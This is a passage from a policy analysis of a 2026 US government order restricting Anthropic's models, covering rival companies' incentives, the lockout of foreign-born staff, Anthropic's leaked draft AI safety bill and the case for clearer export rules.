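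Graylin and Rosenwasser, who favour domestic regulation, accept that heavy-handed rules can protect established companies. But they point to China, where companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the authorities by the end of 2025, each after a security assessment. This shows that a review before release can handle many models without stopping an industry, but it is unclear how easily small companies cope with the process, because nobody counts the models that were never submitted.

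In the United States, the burden on small companies is limited for now because the August framework covers only closed frontier models. Most start-ups build on someone else's model and never need clearance. The framework does hurt the rare company trying to join the leaders, which would be competing with labs whose staff already know the reviewers.

### Does a rival gain?

Amazon, which sells AI models that compete with Claude, reported the bypass that led to the order. Two analysts in Roytburg's article suspected Amazon had something to gain. Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group said Amazon was behind in building frontier models, so a setback for the leader would not hurt it much.

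Amazon had a strong financial reason not to sabotage Anthropic. It had invested about $8 billion in the company, with up to $25 billion more committed, and its stake had produced more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. Sabotage would have been worthwhile only if Amazon expected very large gains for its own models. Amazon's researchers may simply have been worried by what they found. Still, a regime that acts on competitors' reports should expect some to be self-interested.

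OpenAI had a better chance to gain because it sold the closest substitute, and Anthropic did lose ground to it in the third quarter. But Mowshowitz attributes this mostly to the quality of the two companies' models, and Fable had returned on the first day of that quarter. The order gave OpenAI only a brief advantage, because the government asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 on the same day it eased the controls on Mythos. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute had told Axios he thought buyers would conclude that future OpenAI and Google models could disappear in the same way.

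A lab's rivals would gain much more if the government repeatedly restricted only that lab. According to Just Security, it is unclear why the June order singled out Anthropic. A customer who suspects that the government disfavours a lab has a reason to leave it, even if every lab's models are equally risky.

### Locking out the people who build the model

The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American labs are foreign-born. They also cite the research group MacroPolo, which found that more than two thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals bars most of the labs' engineers from their own best models.

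The figures don't support a conclusion that strong. Many foreign-born engineers have become American citizens or permanent residents, and export rules don't treat either group as foreign. Someone who trained abroad may also be American. If half of the foreign-born staff at a lab with the highest share were citizens or permanent residents, the order would bar 35% of its technical staff. The half is a guess, but losing even a fifth of the engineers who understand a model would slow any work on it.

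The government's order in effect required Anthropic to fix its safeguards, but it also barred some of the people best able to fix them from working on the model. The Next Web reports that the order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing both models at the time.

The talks with Washington produced an exemption for these employees after two weeks, but only for Mythos 5. For another four days, they could apparently work on that version, which has fewer safeguards, but not on the public one.

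Two weeks is too short to show whether foreign researchers would leave American labs, or turn down jobs there, under a lasting rule. But a researcher whose job depends on using the newest model takes a risk by joining a company where a letter can end their access overnight. A permanent exemption for vetted staff would remove most of the problem, and the AI Diffusion Rule included one in 2025. The exemption would leave a security risk, since a foreign government can put pressure on an employee's family, but labs also have to guard against spies who are American citizens.

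### The process Anthropic says it would accept

Anthropic does not object to governments blocking models. On 10 June, two days before the order, its chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory outside audits of frontier models and for government power to shut down those with unacceptable risks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026) reports that he compared this to grounding unsafe aircraft. Anthropic objected to the order because it didn't come through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

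The labs disagree about how much power such a process should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's proposal with one that OpenAI had published eight days earlier. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse a release if the model failed its tests, while OpenAI's evaluator could not block anything. OpenAI's version would be less burdensome for labs, but it would give officials who saw a real danger no reason to stop using export letters.

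In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives more of the mechanism:

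- The danger has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would examine labs and their models periodically. Labs could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.
- An evaluator who found an imminent risk of this kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
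- The bill would override some state AI laws.

AI safety advocates disliked Anthropic's leaked draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from two House members. He argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now, and that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

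The critics have a point about the threshold. Amazon's researchers had found flaws that weaker models could also find, so the evidence behind the June order would almost certainly have failed the test of an imminent $1 billion risk. Anthropic would call that a success, but an official who wanted to act on a more alarming bypass might also struggle to prove that the damage was imminent. The company had an obvious interest in a high threshold a month before it sold shares, although it had been asking for legislation since before the order.

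The draft's list of dangers omits one of the government's own reasons for acting. Lutnick warned in his letter that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models. As reported, the draft would let the government block a release over such use only if it involved a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

### Would clear rules reassure anyone?

Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, calls for "clear, enforceable rules of the road" in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. She warns that any firm relying on American models could otherwise be cut off as suddenly as Legion was. Most of the damage recorded in the FutureSearch forecasts came from not knowing how long the order would last, and it faded when the order ended, which gives her view some support.

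A lab that knows it must wait 30 days can budget for the wait. A bank that knows it will get three months' notice before losing a model can sign a contract on that basis and test a replacement in time. The rule on remote access to chips that appeared in BIS's *News and Updates* on 16 November comes closer to providing this predictability than the June letter did. Its thresholds are public, and it gives data centres that already serve restricted customers time to get a licence.

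Skwarczek's worry about permanent oversight is the best reply. A temporary order may harm a lab less than a clear but permanent rule. Clarity also helps only the customers whom the rule allows to buy. A French bank that learns from a published list that it can never buy the best American model can plan better, but it will plan around a different product.

Congress would also have to decide what to do with the powers that Commerce used in June. If a new statute left those powers unchanged, a lab could pass every required test and still receive an export letter. Buyers and investors would then have a second process to worry about.
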